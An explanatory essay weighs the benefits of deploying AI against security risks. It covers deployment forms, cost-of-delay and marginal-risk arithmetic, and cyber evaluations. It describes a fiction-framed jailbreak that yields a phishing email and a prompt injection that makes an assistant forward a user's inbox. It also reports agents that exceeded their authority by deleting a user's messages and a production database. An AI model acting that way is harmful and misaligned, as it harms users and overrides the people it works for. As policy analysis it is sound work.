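# Weighing the benefits of deploying AI against the security risks while defences are still maturing

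## What is being weighed, and what it means for defences to be ready

Deploying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means putting it to use, whether inside the company that built it, with a few chosen partners, as a service for the public, or as a file that anyone can download. Developers often have to decide whether to deploy a finished, useful system while the protections against its misuse or failure are incomplete. Waiting deprives some people of the system's help, but deploying it exposes people, often different ones, to harm that better protections might have prevented.

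Evidence rarely arrives in time to settle whether the benefits of deploying AI outweigh the security risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes an older form of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei has to make such decisions himself as head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

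### Forms of deployment

Some forms of deployment are harder to reverse than others. Internal use is the easiest to reverse and usually comes first. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that leading developers run their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before any release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months, and Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

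A developer can immediately switch off an AI system that only its own staff use. However, the system may have access to things that customers' copies do not, such as training infrastructure, security controls and the model's own weights (the numerical parameters produced by training, which in effect are the model). According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers where a public chatbot could not. Switching the system off ends access to it but does not necessarily undo every consequence of its use. For example, Delaney and colleagues describe how a model or an employee could corrupt the data that will train the next generation of models, causing damage that could compound over time and go unnoticed.

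When a developer releases a system to partners, it gives selected outside organisations access and usually keeps the system on its own servers. The developer knows who the users are and can end their access, but they keep whatever they have already learned.

General access makes a hosted model available to any paying or registered user. The weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, suspend accounts, correct a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. But it cannot take back answers the model has already given, and a rival can use them to make a copy that remains after the original is withdrawn. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes this process, called distillation, in which the rival sends a model great numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. One campaign that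 Anthropic reported involved more than 3 million exchanges. Even that much traffic is hard for a large provider to pick out, given that OpenAI reportedly served over 2 billion queries a day in 2025.

Deploying an agent with authority inside an organisation is harder to reverse because the agent takes actions that may be impossible to undo. An AI agent consists of a model, either hosted or downloaded, and a surrounding program, the wrapper, which holds tools for tasks such as reading files, sending email or booking meetings. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools. To use a tool, the model replies with specially structured text that names it. The wrapper then runs the tool and returns the result, often without notifying the user, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. The organisation can revoke the agent's permissions at any time, but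 it cannot recall an email the agent has sent, and it needs a suitable backup to restore a deleted file. How hard mistakes are to undo depends on the agent's permissions. They are harder to undo if the agent can pay invoices than if it can only read a calendar.

Releasing a model's weights is the most open way to deploy it, since anyone can then download, run and modify the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such a release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can close an open one. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but everyone who saved a copy still has it. The developer also loses the ability to check who the users are, filter inputs and outputs, and see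 what people do with the model. In exchange, users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, researchers can study the model's internals, and defenders can adapt it without depending on a supplier. The choice arises close to the frontier of capability, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months.

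Intermediate arrangements include letting only approved users download a model and releasing it in stages. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should often ask which channel suits a model, as well as whether to release it.

### Three kinds of security risk

People can use an AI system to attack others. Suppose a fraudster wants an email that will trick people into handing over their card details. The model refuses a direct request. The fraudster then asks for help with a novel whose main character, a persuasive employee of a ticket company, writes to a friend about exclusive concert seats, and the model supplies the email. This is a simple jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Rescorla takes the example from published research. The marginal risk, which is how much such help adds to what the fraudster could do anyway, has to be estimated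 separately.

People can also attack the AI system itself. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the system will read. For example, an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and the assistant forwards the whole inbox to an outside address because one message contains a hidden instruction to do so. The attack works because the model receives the user's instructions and the material it is processing as a single stream, and the markers between them do not reliably keep them apart. Rescorla finds that no robust defence is known and that there are reasons to think current designs may not permit one.

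Stealing the model's weights is another attack on the system. The thief gets roughly what an open-weight release would have provided and can then strip out the safeguards. Lahav and Nevo say in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk on defending advanced models, that "you can't be safe if you're not secure." As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways.

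Finally, the AI system can act beyond its authority with no attacker involved. Rescorla mentions, for example, an agent that tried to delete all the messages of the Meta employee using it. This can happen because models respond unpredictably to new inputs, people give imprecise instructions, and an agent turns a wrong output into an action.

Many writers call this last kind of failure a "safety" problem and keep "security" for cases with an adversary, though Rescorla admits that the line blurs. There is good reason to count it with the others in a deployment decision, because a rogue model and a malicious employee can produce the same results. Delaney and colleagues list these as sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and the removal of weights from the developer's control. One risk can also lead to another. Prompt injection can make an agent exceed its authority on a stranger's behalf,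 and stolen weights can be misused.

The main risk depends on how the AI is deployed. When a developer uses a model internally, the main concerns are overreach by the model and abuse by insiders. General access adds thousands of hostile users. For an organisation adopting an agent, prompt injection and ordinary errors matter more than the risk that its own staff will ask for help with a cyberattack.

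### Why benefit and risk rise together

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same ability can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. Finding software vulnerabilities is a clear example. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an outsider make a program do what its makers never intended. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities by reading the code, guessing where it might break and trying inputs until one succeeds. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. A model that is better at finding vulnerabilities is therefore more useful to both. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, a research agency of the US military, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that were already there.

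The capabilities that help attackers and those that help defenders do not fully overlap. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest worry about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploit components and combine these into complete attacks. This ability is of some use to defenders, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious, but attackers probably gain more from it.

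Attackers and defenders with equal ability do not get equal results, because an attacker can succeed with one open flaw, whereas a defender has to find the flaw, fix it and get the fix onto every affected machine. Rescorla thinks attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time, because they have similar tools to defenders and will find many of the same flaws before patches arrive. He also reports a contrary argument from Holley, at the browser maker Mozilla, that a program contains a finite number of defects, so defenders with good enough tools will eventually remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may be right in the long run. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side has the advantage and point out that it depends partly on who gets access to which models.

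In some fields, developers can partly remove a dangerous ability while keeping the useful one. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which developers filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The resulting models strongly resisted later attempts to retrain them for harm and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering seems most promising where the dangerous knowledge forms a distinct body, as in parts of virology. Skill at finding software flaws, however, grows out of general skill with code, so a model without it would probably be a poor programmer. Models can also refuse suspicious requests, but defenders' questions look much like attackers' questions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive refusals can hamper defence.

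An agent's authority ties its benefits to its risks in much the same way. An assistant that can send email can answer messages, but it can also leak information through them. Rescorla concludes more generally that each added capability makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous.

### Three levels of defence

Defence maturity is the extent to which people have built the relevant protections, tested them against attackers who adapt, and put them in place where they are needed. It has to be judged at the level of the model, the developer and the outside world.

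The model's own safeguards come from its training. Developers leave hazardous material out of the data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and expose it to known attacks so that it learns to resist them. These methods have improved but can still be broken. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. When a model's weights are open, only the protections inside the model remain with every copy, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo its safety training.

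The developer's containment and monitoring operate outside the model. They include misuse classifiers (separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), checks on account holders, activity logs, sandboxes (closed environments in which an agent cannot affect outside systems), and protection of the model's weights. Nevo and his co-workers at RAND catalogued 38 ways of attacking AI systems and defined five levels of security against them. Level 3 broadly means security against attackers who are not backed by a state, and level 5 means security that could withstand a country such as China. Bengio and colleagues expect that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. An organisation that adopts an agent must supply part of the containment itself, and Rescorla advises assuming that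 the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

The outside world's readiness covers everything that makes an attack less likely to succeed or easier to survive, whichever model the attacker used. For cyberattacks, this means patched software, networks divided so that an intruder cannot move freely, and offline backups. For biological threats, it includes screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus made such societal resilience a fourth pillar of its research priorities, alongside risk assessment, development and control. Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. No developer can complete this work alone. A software company may publish a patch within days, but each hospital that runs the software still has to install it.

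Whether defences are ready therefore depends on the deployment. In the framework of Tse and colleagues, society's exposure depends on a model's capability, who can access it and where it runs. A release crosses the threshold when that exposure outpaces what society can absorb, so the same model could fall on either side depending on when and where it is released. A developer that keeps a flaw-finding model in-house can tolerate a lot of unpatched software elsewhere, as long as its containment holds. If it publishes the weights, containment no longer offers protection, and safety depends on defences in the outside world and any safeguards that survive inside the model. In either case, some residual risk remains after all safeguards are applied.

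### Who decides, and who bears the consequences

Developers decide whether to release a model, in what form and with which safeguards. Governments set the conditions, which so far have been light. Laws passed in California and New York require leading developers to describe their plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, but Delaney and colleagues observe that neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. The adopter, such as a bank, hospital or ministry, decides whether to connect a system to its mail, files and money. None of them has all the relevant information. The developer has the test results but knows little about the hospital's network, while the hospital is in the opposite position.

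The consequences of deploying AI reach far beyond the organisation that decides to do it. Rescorla sketches a case in which a clinic uses AI to transcribe consultations, which involves the patient, the clinic, the transcription company, the model's provider and the company that keeps the health records. The patient has no dealings with the transcription company, yet a leak there would expose the patient's data. A cyberattack that a model made easier may harm people who have never used AI, and volunteers who maintain widely used software on tiny budgets may have to repair the damage. Bengio and colleagues note that when someone modifies an open-weight model and does harm with it, it is unclear who should be held responsible. A deployment can therefore be a sound choice for the organisation that makes it and a poor one overall. The same is true of a delay, because the people who lose out from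 it mostly had no say in it.

### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do while defences catch up. Much of the disagreement is over whether defences mature through experience of real use, a head start for defenders, or requirements that a developer has to meet before release.

One approach is to deploy a system and learn from its use. The developer releases it widely, watches how people use and abuse it, and repairs faults as they appear. The best argument for this approach is that testing cannot reveal everything. Bengio and colleagues find that some risks emerge only in new deployment contexts, though they recommend no policy.

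Others would start with a defender-first window, in which chosen organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses before the public, and so most attackers, can use it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents as an effort to secure the world's most critical software.

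The strictest position is to hold a system back until its developer shows that it meets set conditions. Amodei proposes mandatory third-party tests of the largest models for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The proposal would also let the government block or reverse a deployment that presents unacceptable risks.

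## Counting the benefits and the cost of delay

Anyone who delays an AI system, even briefly, needs to know what people lose by waiting. That loss is usually far smaller than the value of AI as a whole, because most users already have some AI system and the delay lasts weeks or months.

### Who benefits, and compared with what

An estimate of the benefits starts with the people who would use the system. A model that reads medical scans, writes code and drafts advertisements serves several groups, which differ in size, how soon they would adopt it and what they would gain. For each group, the estimator multiplies the number of people who would use the model in the period by the gain to each of them. Speed of adoption matters because a hospital that needs a year to approve a new tool gains nothing from it in the first six weeks, although a later release may also delay the approval.

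Each user gains only the improvement over the best tool they already have. If a programmer's present assistant finishes a job in 30 minutes and the new model would finish it in 20, the new model saves ten minutes, even if the job would take three hours by hand. Marginal risk is measured in the same way, and a fair weighing uses the same substitutes for both risk and benefit. A developer who argues that a release adds little risk because rivals offer similar models should accept that it adds little benefit for the same reason, unless attackers and ordinary users have different access to the rival models.

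The developer's revenue is a poor measure of the public gain. If a firm would pay up to $100 for a task and the developer charges $40, the firm gains $60 that the revenue leaves out. Revenue can also overstate the gain, because a customer who switches from an equally good rival brings the developer $40 but leaves society no better off. A delay that sends such customers to a competitor may hurt the developer badly but barely affect the public, so it matters who made the estimate. Other gains don't appear in any company's accounts, such as when a volunteer uses a model to repair free software that millions of people run.

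### What a delay costs

Suppose a model would be worth $10 billion a year to its users. Delaying it by six weeks, or 6/52 of a year, would postpone about $1.15 billion of benefit. If users already get $8 billion of that annual value from an existing model, the new one adds only $2 billion a year, and the delay would postpone about $230 million.

A delayed benefit can still arrive later if the need for it can wait. An office that wants to sort its archive can do so six weeks late. If users caught up on all $1.15 billion worth of work as soon as the model appeared, the average job would be three weeks late, and at an interest rate of 5% a year the wait would cost them about $3.3 million. If none of the work could wait, they would lose the whole $1.15 billion. The second loss is nearly 350 times the first, so sorting the uses by urgency improves the estimate more than refining the $10 billion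 figure does. Most uses fall in between. Someone who needed a translation for a meeting on Tuesday has no use for it a month later, but the meeting probably went ahead with a worse translation.

Deaths are the clearest permanent loss from delay. If a diagnostic model would prevent 520 deaths a year from the day of its release, a six-week delay means 60 more deaths. Attacks that a better tool would have prevented can also do permanent harm, since a company can restore its files from a backup but cannot take back stolen medical records. Listing such losses separately before converting anything into money helps identify where to make exceptions to a delay. A developer can often give a hospital or a security team early access while other users wait.

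### What researchers measured in 2026

The best data come from software development, where AI tools spread early and most of the work leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It covered 196,212 pull requests, the bundles of code changes that programmers submit for inclusion in a product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

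AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using the tools, and used data on coworkers from the same month to adjust for company-wide trends. Their preferred estimate is a 46% rise. This figure is uncertain too, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

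They also checked whether staff had inflated the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, features and bug fixes made up a larger share of the total, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that staff were producing more code, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show what the code was worth.

The company's monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, also rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review expanded to cover about 84%. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, so quality does not seem to have collapsed, but this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

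*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a weaker version of the same pattern in public AI projects at 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

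More code helps the public only if it becomes software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the steps from writing code to releasing software for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the current year may have been using it privately. Developers who had adopted three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but issued only 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program).

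Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of checking, combining and releasing it. If output at every stage starts at 1 and human effort stays the same, the standard form of such a model with their estimates is

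y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where x is the output of one stage and y the output of the next. Autocomplete raised the number of lines that developers changed to about 3.3 times its earlier level. The formula turns this into a 55% rise in the number of files they worked on and, four stages later, a 9% rise in releases. The measured rises were 51% and 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code could raise output at the next stage by no more than 59%, because people would still have to do their part. Newer agents also take over some of the later stages, so Demirer and colleagues expect that the gap between code and finished software may narrow.

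App stores provide a further test. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's store, Google's Android store or the store for Chrome browser extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether users have not found them yet. Their data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, so they could understate the benefit.

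Surveys of businesses also find that use has grown faster than results. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the 39% in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 survey drew 1,719 online responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The answers are self-reported, and the effect on earnings could be growing at firms that already see one, even if the share of respondents reporting an effect is flat. Earnings also leave out gains that go to customers through lower prices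 or to staff through easier work.

Counting activity as benefit can therefore greatly inflate the cost of a delay. Suppose the $10 billion in the earlier example came from valuing a 180% rise in commits. If the value were instead proportional to the rise in releases, which was 30%, the model would be worth about $1.7 billion a year, and a six-week delay would postpone about $190 million of benefit instead of $1.15 billion.

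Even that figure may be too high, because these studies mostly measure the effect of adopting a kind of AI tool, whereas delaying a model deprives users only of its improvement over the previous one. The evidence on the size of that improvement conflicts. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among early users of Claude Code rose sharply once Opus 4.5 became Anthropic's best available model. In another study, He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three successive models from the general growth in use. When they added an imaginary release to their data for August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

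### Whether the cost of waiting compounds

So far the example has assumed that each week of delay does about the same harm. *The Deferral Trap* (Mussington, 2026) argues that the harm grows over time. Mussington, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, thinks that institutions that treat scepticism towards AI as the responsible default wrongly assume they can safely wait and adopt it later. He argues that attackers keep improving in the meantime and the risk compounds.

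He supports this with four cases. In Volt Typhoon, hackers linked to China got inside US infrastructure networks, ready to disrupt them. Salt Typhoon penetrated communications systems on a large scale, and groups linked to Iran attacked industrial control systems. The fourth case is Mythos Preview. SC Media's *The deferral trap*, a summary of the paper, lists three ways delay makes things worse: attackers pull further ahead, the institution's staff don't build expertise, and other organisations write the standards.

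The claim that the costs of delay compound is partly right. If an AI tool would prevent $10 million of damage a month, a year's delay costs $120 million, without compounding. If the damage it could prevent grows by 5% a month, the year costs about $159 million. Long delays are then disproportionately expensive, and Mussington has good grounds for saying that the threat is not static. But most of that growth comes from the attackers and would happen whether or not a particular institution adopted AI. Delay compounds in the stricter sense when one month's failure makes the next month's worse, as it can when an intruder stays inside a network and spreads. The four cases show that attackers are capable and active, but not that AI tools would have stopped the intrusions or that slow adopters suffered more than fast ones.

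Lost expertise is more likely to compound, and the software studies can be used to test this roughly. He and colleagues found that developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months with the tools and 1.99 times after nine. If practice caused the improvement, an organisation that starts six months late will stay behind for some time, but they caution that productive developers may simply use the tools more. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the growth in their own data to better models, which a late adopter gets on the first day. They base this on early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change in the period and who showed no such growth. Mussington's argument depends on learning to supervise AI taking longer than learning to use it, which may be true, but neither study measured this.

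The claim about standards is unsupported. SC Media gives no example of an institution that lost influence because it adopted AI late, and a hospital or regulator can send experts to a standards committee without deploying AI.

Mussington's argument also applies more readily to adopters than to developers. A power company that declines to use an available model does not slow its attackers, who can still use it, whereas a developer that delays a release keeps the model from both attackers and defenders. Rising threats are therefore a reason to get capable tools to defenders quickly, but a much weaker reason to give them to everyone at once. Rather than haste, Mussington recommends "governed adoption", which SC Media describes as requiring human judgment before consequential outputs, claims that people can trace to their sources, control over sensitive data, and independent audit records. An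 institution needs time to set these up, so delaying adoption to do that work is more useful than simply waiting.

### Carlini's assessment

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic who also worked on the company's assessment of Mythos Preview, has tried to weigh the benefits and risks of the technology as a whole. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) expands a keynote he gave to researchers who build such models. He tells readers that he would profit from the models' success, and that he would not work at Anthropic if he thought they were definitely bad for society on balance. He asks them to take both facts into account.

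Most of the essay is about harms, including some that have already happened. Carlini describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database, rising electricity bills near data centres, and a lawsuit in which two parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. He also takes more speculative harms seriously, such as help with biological weapons and models that consistently act to cause harm. Both kinds of concern can be valid at once, and he compares the critics who raise them to protesters at a coal plant, some of whom object to the soot on their houses and others to climate change.

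Carlini also counts what people might have done with the same resources. He cites Karen Hao's account of how the Chinese technology company Baidu made its drug discovery researchers suspend their work and give up their chips so it could build a chatbot. People who estimate AI's benefits should subtract such losses, but they rarely do.

On the benefit side, Carlini observes that developers justify the models by appealing to extreme outcomes. Amodei, for example, has written of eliminating most cancers and doubling the human lifespan. Carlini thinks there is a very good chance that the models will prove extremely valuable, but he answers the question in his title with "I don't know", partly because he cannot tell whether progress will soon stall or models will be able to do almost anything within a few years. He adds that people who build the models have a responsibility to find a better answer.

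His essay does not estimate a total for either side, and a decision about one deployment does not require one. Someone who shares his doubts about the whole technology can still estimate what users would lose in six weeks. Hoped-for medical breakthroughs affect that estimate only if the delay would postpone them. If holding back a model for six weeks delayed the cure for a disease that kills a million people a year by the same amount, about 115,000 more people would die. If medical researchers already had the model through early access, the delay would cause none of those deaths. A developer that cites such cures as a reason to release a model to everyone has to explain why the researchers could not have it first.

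## Estimating how much risk a deployment adds

The risk a deployment adds, like its benefit, depends on what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this comparison into a framework that many analyses now use. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which models with downloadable weights increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. The same comparison works for other forms of deployment.

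An assessor who follows the framework first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The assessor then describes how much of this harm already happens, which defences already limit it, and what evidence there is that the model makes it worse. The final steps are to consider how easily defenders could respond and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. On their own, these six did not show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

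Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models successfully. They judged that open models did add risk in the case of fake sexual images of real people, because people with no special skill could use them to produce images of a particular person on a phone or laptop, and victims had already been harmed. The vulnerability result depended on their stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Mythos Preview's ability to build working attacks put that assumption in doubt, so an estimate of marginal risk should include the date it was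 made.

The assessor also has to choose what to compare the deployment with. A developer considering an open-weight release could compare it with no release at all or with a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted service is safe, since people get past its safeguards too. They also acknowledge that the framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of holding a model back, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

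### A worked estimate

To put a number on marginal risk, an estimator needs to know who would attack, what they would use the model for, and whether a substitute would serve them as well. The remaining inputs are how far the model raises their chance of success, how much damage a success does, and how many attempts they make. For one group of attackers and one kind of attack,

expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

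and the marginal risk is this loss with the deployment minus the loss without it.

Suppose skilled criminals make 200 attempts a year to break into company networks, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The ten successes cost $200 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 8%, 16 successes cost $320 million, so the model appears to add $120 million a year in losses.

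That figure assumes that none of the criminals could get the same help elsewhere. Suppose two thirds of them have an equally good substitute. They would succeed 8% of the time whether or not the developer deployed its model, so the loss without the deployment would be $280 million instead of $200 million. The deployment would then add only $40 million.

The model may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If they make 100 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $5 million of damage with each success, they add $10 million a year, which brings the total to $50 million.

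Finally, suppose the deployment adds a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. This adds $100 million a year to the expected cost, twice as much as everything else combined, and brings the total to $150 million. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the estimate | Added loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $150 million |
| Half of skilled attackers have a substitute, instead of two thirds | $170 million |
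| Low-skill attempts double to 200 | $160 million |
| Each skilled success costs $30 million, instead of $20 million | $170 million |
| The chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, instead of 0.1% | $60 million |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1%, instead of 0.1% | $1,050 million |

Police reports and insurance claims give some idea of how often ordinary attacks succeed and what they cost. Nobody has comparable records for a $100 billion attack, so an estimator could not rule out either of the last two rows. The least certain input therefore has the largest effect on the result, and better data on ordinary crime would barely reduce the uncertainty. It helps to report the $50 million and the chance of catastrophe separately. Adding them also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million, which many people would dispute.

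### Describing the attacker

Developers use the terms "skilled" and "low-skill" loosely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) compared how twelve developers' safety policies described potential attackers. Magic, which builds coding models, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker.

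The risk a model adds depends on the attacker, because a model can help one kind of attacker a great deal and another hardly at all. Two developers might both report that their models add little risk, even though one tested how much its model helps novices and the other tested experts. As Zhang points out, their results look comparable but start from different baselines.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. For example, skill with AI ranges from writing prompts to altering a model's weights and beyond, and money ranges from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million.

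A test designed for one attacker could miss most of the help that a model gives another, even if both could be described as "moderately capable". One of Zhang's hypothetical attackers is a lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to work. This person already knows the biology, so an evaluator should test whether the model helps with planning, using participants with similar training. Another is a gang of five criminals who are good with AI tools and have at least $50,000, but know little about their targets and want to finish within a week. For them, the evaluator should test whether the model speeds up research on a target.

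The choice of which attacker to assume matters most for an open-weight release, because the developer cannot later ban someone who turns out to be more capable than expected. An expert can retrain the model, so a test that represents experts should include retraining. Zhang found that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major open-weight developers, had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they were guarding against.

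An estimate also needs to account for how many such people exist and how often they would try, which a profile leaves out. Zhang also built the scheme from published research, so it is unclear whether different evaluators would assign the same attacker the same levels.

### Measuring the change in success

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one range, "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. From its first access to the network, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

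Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in the institute's first test and 6 of 10 in a later one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These results are good evidence that models can now carry out long attacks without help, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview's success rate had doubled between tests. Two sets of ten runs with the same underlying success rate would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time.

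An estimator also can't use 60% in the formula as the chance of breaking into a real company, because the ranges have no staff fighting back, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The ranges show more about what the model can do alone than about how much it adds to a criminal's existing skill. The model's main effect may be to increase the number of attempts. A range run at AISI's usage limit cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time, so an attacker with a capable enough model could try many more networks.

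Tests can also understate a model's ability. Zhang cites an AISI finding that models solve more cyber tasks when given more computing power, so evaluators who allow only a little may miss what a well-funded attacker could achieve. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

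A randomised trial measures added risk more directly, because it compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. In one trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, which is four people and five people respectively if the groups were about equal in size.

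The trial gives no sign that the models helped novices finish, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. In the worked example, an increase from 5% to 8% was worth $120 million a year, and a trial of this size would probably miss such an increase. The result also does not cover people with laboratory training or the stronger models released since.

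By contrast, Zhang reports an experiment in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. Both findings can be right, since a person may know the correct procedure and still fail to carry it out. If practical skill is the main obstacle, a test of knowledge will overstate the risk, at least for novices.

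### How soon a substitute arrives

In the worked example, attackers' access to substitute models cuts the added risk from $120 million to $40 million, so an estimator needs to know which substitutes they can get. Open-weight models are the most dependable substitutes because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use. A rival's hosted model may score just as well on tests but be much less useful to an attacker who cannot get past its safeguards.

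AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open model to an earlier closed model with the same results and comparing their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to people with little security experience to those that usually require ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

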